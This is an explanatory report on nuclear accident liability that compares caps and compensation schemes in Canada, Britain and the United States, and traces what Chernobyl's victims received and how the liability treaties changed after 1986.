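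The international conventions allow unlimited liability, although the Canada Gazette statement rejects it as incompatible with "international frameworks and insurance market realities". Japan, which like Canada belongs to the CSC, has unlimited liability, as do Germany and Switzerland, which belong to the Paris Convention. Insurers can't sell unlimited cover, but an operator's liability can exceed the financial security it must hold. Canada could require C$1.2 billion of insurance and still let victims claim the rest from the operator, as Germany does.

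A better argument for a cap tied to insurance is that a company that owns one reactor and little else could pay almost nothing beyond its policy, so removing its cap would help victims very little and might deter lenders. The argument is much weaker for a large utility with many plants. Operators can also provide financial security without insurance. German utilities met most of their €2.5 billion requirement by promising to cover one another.

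Raising the cap costs little, at least at these levels. The Canada Gazette estimates that all the proposed increases would add about C$3 million a year to operators' premiums, or less than 50 cents a year for each household in Ontario. Insurers told the government that they had the capacity to cover the higher limits. Operators supported the changes, which include lower limits for small reactors.

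However, C$3 million is a lot for the risk, if the official estimates are right. Canada Gazette puts severe core damage at less than once in 100,000 reactor-years for modern reactors. At that rate, Canada's 17 reactors would together have one such accident in about 5,900 years, and the expected payout on the extra C$200 million of cover would be at most C$34,000 a year. A small part of the new premiums is for other nuclear facilities, but that can hardly explain why they are almost ninety times the expected payout. Insurers may distrust the estimate, especially for older reactors, and they also need a return on the capital they hold against a very rare loss.

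Canada's list of benefits mentions safety only in passing, as one of several policy objectives. It includes less exposure for taxpayers and more money for victims, but not the possibility that operators with more to lose might run their plants better. The document also warns that higher premiums could leave operators less money for upgrades. This suggests that the officials who set the cap see it mainly as a way to fund compensation.

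### Britain's gap in cover

Britain has set a higher liability limit than the Paris minimum. Its operators owed at most £140 million per accident until the end of 2021. The limit rose to €700 million in 2022 and has gone up by €100 million a year since, to €1.1 billion in 2026. In 2027 it will reach €1.2 billion, and the operator will be responsible for the whole second layer, which the state pays in France. The operator would then bear 1.2% of the damage in a €100 billion accident, compared with 0.7% under the Paris minimum.

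The revised treaties made operators liable for injuries claimed 10 to 30 years after an accident, mostly cancers. Munby (2021), the energy department's top civil servant, told Parliament in *HMG indemnity for a gap in nuclear market insurance* that the British market would not fully insure this liability. *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ)*, by UKGI, the body that advises on such guarantees, attributes the gap to "insufficient commercial capacity". Previously, the government could choose whether to pay such claims, and it had never paid one. It decided to sell operators the missing cover itself, at a price calculated by its own actuaries.

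The arrangement was meant to be temporary and reviewed every year, but insurers still could not offer full cover in 2026. Operators took up €960 million of the state's cover that year, according to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026). British law makes the operator liable for late cancers, but the state would therefore pay for many of them. As with private insurance, the operator has its full incentive to prevent them only if the charge for cover varies with each plant's safety.

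Sources disagree on how much insurers' capacity limits the caps elsewhere. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that compensation after a major accident would fall short because insurers lacked the capacity to cover operators' full requirements, according to World Nuclear News' *Study examines nuclear liability insurance market*. But one chapter of that study, the European Commission's *Increasing NTPL Capacity for the Future*, describes a market driven by demand, in which many insurers could offer more cover than the law currently requires.

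Both findings could be true, since insurers might sell more cover for damaged property while refusing to cover cancer claims made thirty years later. Operators have little reason to buy more cover than the law demands, so the amount sold today partly reflects the caps themselves. A government that bases a new cap on what insurers now provide will therefore tend to set it close to the existing one.

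### Lower limits for small reactors

Several companies want to build reactors much smaller than today's, and governments are considering whether their operators should be liable for less. In Britain, the full €1.2 billion limit would apply to a small power reactor from 2027 unless the rules change. The UK government's *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026), a call for evidence from March, asked whether to keep that limit, set a lower fixed one or use a scale based on output or risk, but took no position.

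A lower limit for small reactors would not reduce what the treaties guarantee to victims, because the state has to make up the difference. The choice is therefore how much of the cost to move from reactor companies to taxpayers. Small reactors contain less radioactive material, which supports a lower limit, as with India's graded caps. But Britain's existing gas-cooled reactors each produce about 500 megawatts of electricity, around the top of the government's range for small reactors, and their operators have to bear the full amount.

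Canada has proposed that the operator of a commercial reactor of up to 1,400 megawatts of thermal power be liable for C$60 million plus C$600,000 per megawatt. The first small reactor planned at Darlington in Ontario will produce about 870 megawatts of heat, so its operator would owe C$582 million and the federal government would cover the next C$618 million. The operator would owe more per megawatt (about C$670,000) than the operator of a 2,800-megawatt reactor under the C$1.2 billion cap (about C$430,000). But a small reactor can do more than C$1.2 billion in damage, and the discount reduces the share its operator bears even if the total available to victims stays the same.

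The UK government extended the deadline for its call for evidence from 1 June to 14 June. In August, the law firm DWF's *Small modular reactors and the UK's nuclear regulatory reset* (2026) noted that the call had closed but mentioned no decision. The government appears to have published no response by early December.

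## How the US Price-Anderson Act spreads liability across all reactor owners

In the United States, the owners of other reactors would pay most of the compensation after a large accident. Victims would have about $16 billion available, compared with €1.5 billion in France. However, the company whose reactor failed would bear about the same small part of the damage in both countries.

### From federal money to industry money

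Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), companies warned that they would withdraw unless Congress limited their liability. Insurers would cover only about $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made owners buy all the insurance they could get, and the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more on their behalf (an indemnity). The Act capped liability at the total, $560 million.

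Reactor owners paid a fee for the federal promise. OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210* gives a standard rate of $30 a year per megawatt of thermal power. At that rate, the owner of a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would have paid $90,000 a year, regardless of the reactor's safety record.

In 1975 Congress began replacing federal money with the retrospective premium, a payment that every owner of a large reactor owes only if an accident occurs at any covered reactor. The maximum premium was initially $5 million per reactor. Congress left the total liability cap at $560 million, so each new reactor reduced the government's share.

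| Source of money, $ million | 1957 | 1978 | November 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 60 | 140 | 160 | 500 |
| Premiums from reactor owners | 0 | 315 | 400 | 15,760 |
| Federal government | 500 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 560 | 560 | 560 | 16,260 |

Federal money for large reactors ended in November 1982, when the 80th received its licence, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). By then, consumer prices had more than tripled since 1957, so the unchanged cap had lost over two-thirds of its value. Since 1982, the cap has been the sum of the insurance and the premiums. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC adjusts it for inflation at least every five years.

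### The layers today

Each reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The limit was the same in 2026, according to *Insurance*, a page from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells these policies. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its policy in 2025.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of 95 reactors share the excess equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor. If claims and legal costs exceed that as well, a 5% surcharge can raise the limit to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the 95 as the 94 operating reactors and San Onofre Unit 1, which still participates. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) also counted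 94 licensed reactors in August 2026. When a reactor leaves the pool, victims of a future accident lose up to $166 million of cover, because the remaining owners do not make up the difference.

Owners pay into this second layer only after an accident, so the roughly $15 billion that the NRC describes it as containing is not held in a fund. Each owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. Together they could pay about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners would then repay with interest. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC can pay in its place, claim the plant and its revenue as security, and revoke the licence.

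If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". The president has 90 days to propose a plan after a court finds that damages may exceed the cap. The Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress can tax reactor owners, so they cannot be certain that their payments would end at the cap, but it might hesitate to tax an industry that generates a fifth of the country's electricity.

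### A $100 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one American reactor causes $100 billion of damage. The last column of the table applies the upgrade from the earlier example, now in dollars. The upgrade costs $300,000 a year and halves the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage | Average yearly saving from the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
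| The site's insurer | $500 million | 0.5% | $2,500 |
| The owner of the failed reactor | $166 million | 0.17% | $830 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | 15.6% | $78,000 |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $83.7 billion | 83.7% | $418,700 |

A family that lost a $200,000 house would receive about $32,500 if a court divided the money in proportion to losses, roughly ten times the French payment. The family might wait years and might get less, because some legal costs come out of the same total. When liability may exceed the cap, insurers and owners can pay out only 15% of the limit, about $2.4 billion, before a court approves further payments. The plan for distributing the rest has to allow for injuries not yet discovered.

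The cap could be higher if several reactors failed together, as three did at Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion, because it counts the second layer once for each failed reactor. Every owner in the country would then owe nearly $500 million for each reactor it owns.

### What pooling does to one owner's incentives

The owner of the failed reactor and its insurer together bear 0.67% of the damage, almost the same as the 0.7% that a French operator bears through its insurance. The American owner alone bears 0.17%. Buying the upgrade would save it $830 a year in expected premiums, plus up to $2,500 if its insurer cut the price of its policy to match. The owner would therefore refuse the upgrade, as the French operator would.

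The other owners would together save $78,000 a year. If one company owned all 95 reactors, it would bear about 16% of the damage from an accident of this size. It would still not spend $300,000 on the upgrade, but it would spend $80,000, while the owner of a single reactor would not. Separate owners could get the same result by helping to pay for improvements at one another's plants or by insisting on them.

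Reactor owners have good reason to press one another to improve safety. If every reactor has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, the owner of one reactor can expect to pay an average of about $156,000 a year for accidents at the other 94 and only $1,700 for accidents at its own. American operators do inspect one another's plants. But an upgrade that halved the risk at one reactor would save each of the other owners only $830 a year, so each would prefer someone else to do the persuading. A company with 20 reactors has more reason to act, since it would owe $3.3 billion after an accident at any US plant.

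Owners also pay the same premium for the best-run reactor as for the worst. The NRC could charge less for a reactor that was smaller or in a safer location until Congress removed that power in 1988. If owners shared the bill in proportion to the assessed risk of their reactors, halving a reactor's risk would roughly halve its owner's premium, saving about $79,000 a year. Victims would receive the same total. But it would be hard to agree on each plant's risk, and owners would have an incentive to dispute the assessment as well as to improve the plant.

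Pooling does even less to encourage owners to limit an accident once it has begun. Between $500 million and the cap, each extra dollar of damage costs the owner of the failed reactor about one cent. In a $5 billion accident, that owner would pay about $47 million. The other owners together would pay 94 times as much, but they could do little from outside the plant during the accident.

Pooling helps with the judgment-proof problem. A utility that owns one reactor might go bankrupt within days of a meltdown, but the other owners would still have working plants and income. This protection would weaken if the accident led the government to close similar reactors, since many owners would then lose revenue just as their premiums came due.

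### Proof of fault and Three Mile Island

The 1957 Act left the rules on fault to state law, and nobody knew how state courts would treat a reactor accident. In 1966 Congress authorised contract terms under which owners give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that they were not negligent. This interfered less with state law than imposing strict liability directly would have.

Owners also waive the right to invoke state time limits if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Congress originally set an outer limit of ten years from the accident, extended it to twenty in 1975 and abolished it in 1988. Someone who develops cancer 40 years after a severe American accident could therefore still sue, whereas the revised treaties generally bar claims after 30 years.

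This waiver of defences applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* lists the two conditions: a substantial release or radiation level outside the site, and substantial actual or probable damage there. After a lesser accident, victims must rely on state law and may need to prove negligence.

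The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) found that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 did not qualify because it failed the first condition. Public Citizen, a campaign group that had asked for the opposite finding, objected that the decision left the owner free to use defences against people seeking damages.

Many people near the plant received money quickly anyway. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses.

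The Three Mile Island payments all fit within the first layer, and no other American accident has exceeded it, so the pool of retrospective premiums remains untested. Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can promptly pay thousands of dollars per family, but we can't infer much from it about how the owners of 95 reactors would respond to a $15 billion bill.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

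In 1973, an environmental group, a labour organisation and residents near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued, arguing that the cap was unconstitutional. A federal district court agreed, holding that the $560 million cap bore no rational relation to the possible damage, encouraged irresponsibility and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost.

To bring the case, the residents had to show that the cap affected them. The courts accepted that Duke probably could not have completed and run the plants without it. This fits Shavell's argument that capping damages leads to more of a dangerous activity, though here attracting private investment was one of Congress's stated aims.

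The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978. It treated the cap as economic regulation, which it would strike down only if Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The Court accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but noted that Congress had treated $560 million as a starting point. It thought an accident with damages above the cap was extremely unlikely, and it relied on Congress's promise to act if one happened.

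It also found that victims got a fair exchange. Without the Act, they might win unlimited damages from a utility that could not pay them. The first people to sue might take all the money, leaving none for those whose cancers appeared later. The Act gave victims a guaranteed fund, a plan for sharing it and, after a severe accident, payment without proof of fault.

The Court rejected the claim that the cap encourages irresponsibility, because the cap did not weaken the licensing process and because a utility would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident nine months later supports the second reason, since the cleanup cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for liability. But once a reactor is ruined, such losses give the utility little reason to limit how much radiation reaches the neighbours. The Court also only had to decide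 whether Congress had acted rationally, so its ruling is weak evidence that the cap has no effect on safety.

The Court's view of the odds has held up better than its critics might expect, although the margin is uncertain. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5% probability of core damage over ten years. This seems to refer to the whole American fleet and, if so, amounts to about one core-damage accident per 19,000 reactor-years. Most such accidents would cost less than today's cap, which is 29 times the 1978 figure without adjusting for inflation. According to the report, though, some rare accidents could exceed it.

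### Small reactors and federal contractors

Reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity are outside the pool. Their owners need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on capacity and the local population. The federal government pays for damage beyond that, up to a total of $560 million.

The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors. One policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, so in a $560 million accident, the insurer would pay 13% and taxpayers 87%. The plant would have a total capacity of 462 megawatts. TerraPower's planned plant in Wyoming would have a single 345-megawatt reactor, but its owner would need $500 million of insurance and would have to join the pool. Lower requirements may be justified for smaller reactors, but a threshold based on each reactor's capacity gives companies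 a reason to divide a plant into small units.

Some reactors above 100 megawatts also get a discount. Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one site count as a single reactor if their combined capacity is at most 1,300 megawatts. The owner of six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would therefore owe one premium of $165.9 million instead of six premiums totaling almost $1 billion.

Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities have the most generous terms. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) traces their federal indemnity back to 1957. The government can cover their entire liability, up to a cap of $16.6 billion per accident, so a fully indemnified contractor pays none of it.

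The Department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for deliberate violations. This resembles Shavell's idea of compensating victims from one source and deterring injurers with a separate fine, but his fine would equal the uncompensated harm. A nonprofit contractor's civil penalties cannot exceed its management fees under the contract, which are tiny compared with a $16.6 billion accident. The government therefore has to rely mainly on supervision and the contractor's wish to keep its contract.

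### Extension to 2065 and the 2026 bills

In March 2024 Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate. The extension also raised the indemnity for contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, but did not change the domestic layers. Earlier renewals gave Congress regular chances to rewrite the Act, and it used some of them to add the waiver of defences and the retrospective premiums. The next reports on whether to change the Act are not due until 2061.

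The U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April 2026, would apply the rules for federal contractors to any nuclear activity that the Department of Energy authorises and regulates, giving some commercial projects the same kind of cover. These could include plants on federal land and plants that sell electricity to federal power agencies. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lee, chairs the Senate energy committee (Portuondo, 2026, *Lee bill would give DOE broad authority over nuclear test reactors*).

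The Department could require these plants' owners to buy some insurance, but federal money would cover the rest up to the contractors' cap. The owners would pay no retrospective premiums, and the rest of the industry would lose its financial interest in how safely they ran their plants. For a $100 billion accident, the industry's share of the cost could fall from 16% to almost nothing.

The bill was still in Lee's committee in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November the House passed six other nuclear bills, mostly about licensing.

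The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* does not list Lee's bill, which appears to have made no further progress by early December.

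## What Chernobyl's victims received, and how the treaties changed

Chernobyl's victims had no operator to claim from and no court to claim in, both of which the Paris and Vienna conventions and the Price-Anderson Act provide. The Soviet state ran the plant, in what is now Ukraine. When the fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union had joined no liability treaty and had no special law on nuclear damage. It refused to pay foreign victims anything, so people in every affected country depended on what their own government chose to give them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA put the accident's cost over the next two decades at hundreds of billions of dollars, though nobody has precise figures.

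### Governments that paid their own farmers

The best-documented foreign programme is West Germany's. Werner Eich, an official at the office that paid the claims, described it in workshop proceedings posted online by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). In early May 1986 the government's radiation experts advised farmers to keep dairy cows off fresh grass and the public to avoid fresh leafy vegetables. Farmers had to buy extra fodder, and growers destroyed lettuce and spinach that nobody would buy. Most of the losses Germany paid for came from people following this advice.

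German law already covered foreign accidents. If victims in Germany could get less from the country where the accident happened than under German law, the federal government had to make up the difference, up to DM 1 billion. Officials kept the claims simple. Dairy farmers received 15 pfennigs for each litre their cows produced while kept indoors, normally for up to 12 days, so a farm producing 300 litres a day could receive DM 540. The first payments arrived on 5 June, 40 days after the explosion.

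In the first year the office handled about 313,000 applications and paid DM 291 million, or about DM 930 per application. It rejected about 4,500, and only 116 cases went to court. Payments eventually reached nearly DM 500 million (about €250 million). Norbert Pelzer, a German delegate at the workshop, thought only half of this was legally required. The rest went to businesses such as travel agencies and dairies, whose purely economic losses German law would not normally have covered.

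The programme was fast but expensive to run. Pelzer cited an insurance industry estimate of DM 500 to administer one claim, which would be about DM 150 million for 300,000 claims. That may be too high for a scheme that paid most people by formula, and Eich said the full cost was hard to estimate because so many authorities had helped. Destroying contaminated milk powder cost about another DM 50 million.

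Germany also rejected most claims from people who believed the radiation had damaged their health. East German farmers received nothing from the programme, even after reunification. But hunters were still being paid in 2001 for game too radioactive to sell, at DM 400 for an adult wild boar. These payments totalled less than DM 28,000 that year, but they had risen every year since 1995. The treaties' ten-year deadline for property claims would have barred claims made that late.

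Other governments did something similar on a smaller scale. Sweden compensated farmers and reindeer herders, and a Swedish delegate at the same workshop recalled a sum of 50 million kronor. A British delegate believed his government was still paying sheep farmers in Cumbria and North Wales fifteen years after the accident. Taxpayers in the affected countries bore all of these costs. The Soviet Union therefore paid for none of the harm abroad, and these payments gave it no reason to run its reactors more carefully.

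### Why no state brought a claim

Before paying farmers, the German government required them to transfer their claims against whoever had caused the damage, up to the amount of the payment. It therefore acquired hundreds of thousands of claims against the Soviet operator. Its guidelines discouraged farmers from suing because of "exceptional difficulties", and the government never brought an international claim.

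Many people threatened to seek compensation from the Soviet Union. Malone's 1987 article *The Chernobyl Accident* lists a Belgian farmer who wanted $1,500, an Italian who sued for $730 and the state of Oregon, which planned to bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests. The European Parliament called for compensation for western European farmers, and the West German government demanded it. Malone thought that the Soviet Union was certainly responsible under international law, but that recovering money was uncertain and enforcement virtually impossible.

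The main precedent was the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged forests in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay. But Canada and the United States had signed a treaty to send that dispute to arbitration. The Soviet Union made no such agreement and had not accepted the International Court of Justice's authority to hear such claims.

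Claimants would also have had trouble proving that the accident caused their losses. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, the Soviet Union asserted after the accident that no release had harmed other countries. It could also have blamed a German grower's lost lettuce on advice from Bonn, especially where German states had recommended different radiation limits. Fault would have been easier to show because, as Malone notes, the Soviet Union acknowledged negligence.

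Governments also had reasons to avoid setting a precedent for compensation. Britain considered seeking compensation but hesitated, because Scandinavian countries might have used the precedent to claim for acid rain from British power stations. Any country with its own reactors had a similar worry. If states had to pay for all the harm their reactors did abroad, West Germany or Sweden might one day owe far more than its farmers lost in 1986. These concerns probably mattered at least as much as the legal obstacles, because governments could have pressed a diplomatic claim without going to court.

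In the *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991), an Austrian resident tried to sue the Soviet Union in Austria for injury to health. The claimant argued that Austrian courts had jurisdiction because the Soviet Union owned property in Austria, which raised the question of whether its embassy, a cultural institute and other buildings were immune from seizure. Another issue was whether suing in the Soviet Union would have been impossible or unreasonable, for instance because its courts would automatically be biased. The claimant also needed Austrian law to allow damages for pollution from abroad. Even after winning in full, the claimant could have collected no more than the value of the Soviet property that Austrian officials could seize.

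### Benefits inside the former Soviet Union

The worst damage was in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people within weeks, and twenty years later about five million people still lived in contaminated areas. In 1991, the Soviet Union's last year, lawmakers created a system of Chernobyl benefits, which the three new countries inherited and expanded. People qualified by belonging to a category, such as clean-up workers, evacuees or residents of a contaminated district, and did not have to sue anyone.

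The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three governments, reviewed the results in 2005. It found that as many as 7 million people were receiving benefits. In Ukraine, these and other Chernobyl costs still took 5–7% of government spending each year, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. A For-UA news report lists monthly payments, preference in university admissions and annual therapeutic holidays among the benefits. It also gives the Forum's estimate that perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 people were still severely affected, which would be less than 3% of the recipients.

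The number of people in Ukraine classed as permanently disabled by the accident, including children, rose from 200 in 1991 to 91,219 in 2001. Illnesses that take years to appear and the small number of cases registered when the system was new could explain part of the rise, but the Forum pointed out that the effects of radiation decline over time. People also had good reason to apply for disability status because it brought an income in a collapsing economy. Because victims were paid by category, they didn't have to prove what had caused an illness, which is nearly impossible. But this spread the money over millions of people, so those who had suffered most had to compete with everyone else for it.

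A legal right to compensation did not guarantee payment. In October 1986 the Soviet military called up Anatoly Burdov to work on the clean-up, where he received a large dose of radiation. In 1991 experts linked his poor health to the radiation, which entitled him to compensation. When the money did not come, he sued the social security office in the Russian town of Shakhty and won in 1997 and again in 1999, but bailiffs told him the office had no funds.

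Burdov received about 113,000 roubles (roughly $4,000) in March 2001, after he had taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Burdov v. Russia* (2002), the court held that a state cannot cite lack of money as an excuse for not paying a court award, and gave him €3,000 for the delay. Russia fell behind on his later awards too. By 2009, when he won a second case there, the court had ruled against Russia in more than 200 cases over awards that were unpaid or paid late, many of them unrelated to Chernobyl. It ordered Russia to create a remedy in its own courts.

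Burdov's position was much like that of someone with a claim against a judgment-proof operator, although the former Soviet states were not bankrupt as a company can be. Court officers can at least seize the property of a company that refuses to pay, but in Burdov's case the officers worked for the same state as the debtor.

### What the Vienna Convention would have paid

If the Soviet Union had belonged to the Vienna Convention and set the lowest liability cap the convention allowed, the operator would have owed about $50 million at the gold price of the time. That is 0.025% of losses of $200 billion, so a family that had lost $20,000 would have received $5 as its proportional share. West Germany's payments alone, worth roughly $230 million in 1986, were more than four times the operator's $50 million.

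German farmers wouldn't have received even their $5, because the convention applied only to damage in member countries, and in 1986 Yugoslavia was its only European member. West Germany, Sweden and Britain belonged to the Paris Convention, which had no link to it. Soviet membership would have given foreign victims a chance of compensation only if their countries had joined the same treaty, although some people thought it would have given foreign victims in general that chance, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA.

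If the Soviet Union had joined the convention without setting a cap, its liability would have been unlimited and backed by a superpower's treasury. In principle, this would have been worth much more to victims. But Soviet courts would have decided the claims. The convention prevents a state from claiming immunity when victims sue, but not when they try to seize its property, so foreign victims who won would still have depended on the Soviet government's willingness to pay.

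Liability also probably would not have made the reactor safer. Most of the harm fell on the Soviet Union's own territory, and the state paid for much of it, so in a sense it already bore a larger share of its risk than any Western operator. The state still built reactors without a full containment structure. Technicians at Chernobyl disabled the emergency cooling system to run a test, but a 1992 review by the IAEA's safety advisers put more of the blame on the reactor's design.

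The designers and managers who took those risks did not have to pay for an accident, and their superiors rewarded them for building quickly and meeting production targets. A private operator's owners lose money when the company pays damages, which gives them a reason to supervise its managers. When a state pays, the loss falls on taxpayers, who in the Soviet Union could not vote the government out. One accident in one unusual political system is weak evidence about state operators in general. But it suggests that a large bill for the state, whether for a reactor or for an AI system that a government builds itself, does little for safety unless it affects the people in charge personally.

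### Wider cover after 1986

The first reform, the Joint Protocol of 1988, dealt with the gap between the two treaties. It took effect in 1992 and lets victims in a member country of one convention claim under the other as if their country belonged to it. The convention that the reactor's country belongs to governs the whole accident. Germany and Ukraine now both belong to the protocol, so after an accident in Ukraine, a German farmer would claim from the Ukrainian operator under the Vienna Convention.

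The protocol gave more people a right to claim without providing more money. Šoljan (1998), in *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, observes that this made joining less attractive. If $50 million is too little for victims in Vienna countries, letting victims in Paris countries claim as well makes everyone's payment smaller. The extra claims also don't increase deterrence, because the operator's total liability stays the same.

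The 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention raised the minimum liability to 300 million SDR and also widened the types of damage that operators must pay for. The old text covered death, injury and damage to property, and left other losses to the law of the court hearing the case. The new one adds economic losses and the costs of restoring the environment and of preventive measures, though the court's law still determines how far most of these are covered. Many of the German claims in 1986 were for losses of this kind.

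Šoljan reports that insurers objected to parts of the new definition and wanted to pay for preventive measures only when the authorities had ordered them, because otherwise people might claim for almost anything, including going on holiday. The protocol also covers measures against a grave and imminent threat of damage, even if no radiation escapes. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, this worried Ukraine, whose neighbours might have treated the crumbling shelter over the Chernobyl reactor as a permanent threat.

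Few countries with reactors have accepted these terms. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2026 table of national rules lists 16 countries that have ratified the 1997 protocol, of which only Argentina, Belarus, Romania and the United Arab Emirates run nuclear power plants. Russia has not signed it. When the agency last updated Ukraine's entry, in 2011, Ukraine had signed but not ratified the protocol, and it capped operators' liability at 150 million SDR, or about $205 million. Under that cap, the operator would pay only about 0.1% of the cost of a $200 billion accident, four times the share under the old minimum.

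### State liability and the satellite that fell on Canada

After Chernobyl, some governments wanted to make states themselves liable for damage their reactors cause abroad. In February 1987 the IAEA's governing board asked its staff to consider whether this needed a new treaty. Supporters argued that only a state could pay for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Making states pay might also improve safety, since governments license and inspect reactors and could reduce their own risk by doing it well.

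A draft resolution at the IAEA's 1988 conference called for more work on "international liability". Šoljan reports that delegates replaced the phrase with a vaguer one because they feared that a debate about state liability would distract governments from improving the rules for operators. A committee set up in 1990 was asked to study both state liability and the operator rules. After seven years, it kept the operator as the liable party and allowed public money to supplement what the operator pays.

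The public money is limited, so the states with reactors avoided unlimited liability to their neighbours. This left a gap in compensation, but state liability has weaknesses too. If taxpayers covered all damage above the operator's cap, the operator would be no more careful unless the state charged it for the risk or regulated it more strictly. Victims would also need their own government to make the claim, and governments were reluctant to do so in 1986.

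Many of the same states had already accepted unlimited liability for satellites. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is strictly liable for damage the object causes on the ground, with no cap. The injured country claims through diplomatic channels and does not have to go through the launching state's courts first. If the two governments cannot agree, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

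The one well-known claim arose on 24 January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, almost empty area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability. The convention's definition of damage does not mention clean-up costs, which may help explain why Canada accepted half of what it claimed.

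The Soviet Union thus paid when a small reactor fell on Canadian wilderness, but not when a large one contaminated farmland across Europe. The treaty it had signed probably helped persuade it to negotiate in the first case. The sum was also trivial for a superpower, and paying Canada would not invite claims from twenty other countries. States could accept unlimited liability for satellites because they expected the damage to be small, whereas a reactor accident could cost more than a government's annual budget. The space convention therefore shows that states will sign a treaty with uncapped liability, but it provides little evidence about whether they would honor one after a disaster.

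### Which foreign victims can claim now

Someone harmed by a foreign reactor today has to know which treaties their own country and the reactor's country have joined. The revised Paris Convention covers damage in its member countries and in members of the Vienna Convention that have joined the Joint Protocol. It also covers countries with no nuclear installations, such as Austria, even if they have joined none of these treaties. A country outside the treaties that does have installations is covered only if its law offers equivalent benefits. The revised Vienna Convention covers damage anywhere, but lets members exclude non-member countries that have installations and don't offer equivalent benefits.

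Austria has also made it easier to sue at home. A 1998 law sets no cap on liability and lets courts in the district where the damage occurred hear claims. This helps with some of the problems the Chernobyl claimant faced, but someone who wins a judgment against a foreign operator can still collect only if the operator has property in Austria or a foreign court is willing to enforce the judgment.

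The largest gap in Europe concerns Russia, which belongs to the original Vienna Convention but not to the Joint Protocol. The Leningrad nuclear plant stands on the Gulf of Finland and still has reactors of the Chernobyl type. After an accident there, people in Estonia could claim under the Vienna Convention because their country belongs to it, but people across the gulf in Finland, which belongs to the Paris Convention instead, could not.

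Even covered victims can have weaker claims than people in the country where the reactor is. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table shows how much this varies.

| Country of the reactor | Liability for damage at home | Liability for damage abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Unlimited | At most €1.2 billion |
| Sweden | Unlimited | Unlimited in Denmark, Finland, Norway and countries with no nuclear installations; reciprocity elsewhere |
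| Spain | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion in Brussels countries; €700 million in other Paris or Joint Protocol countries and those with no nuclear installations; reciprocity elsewhere |

Reciprocity gives governments a reason to raise their own limits, since higher limits can improve their residents' claims abroad. But victims may receive less because of a limit that their own legislature set to benefit a different industry.

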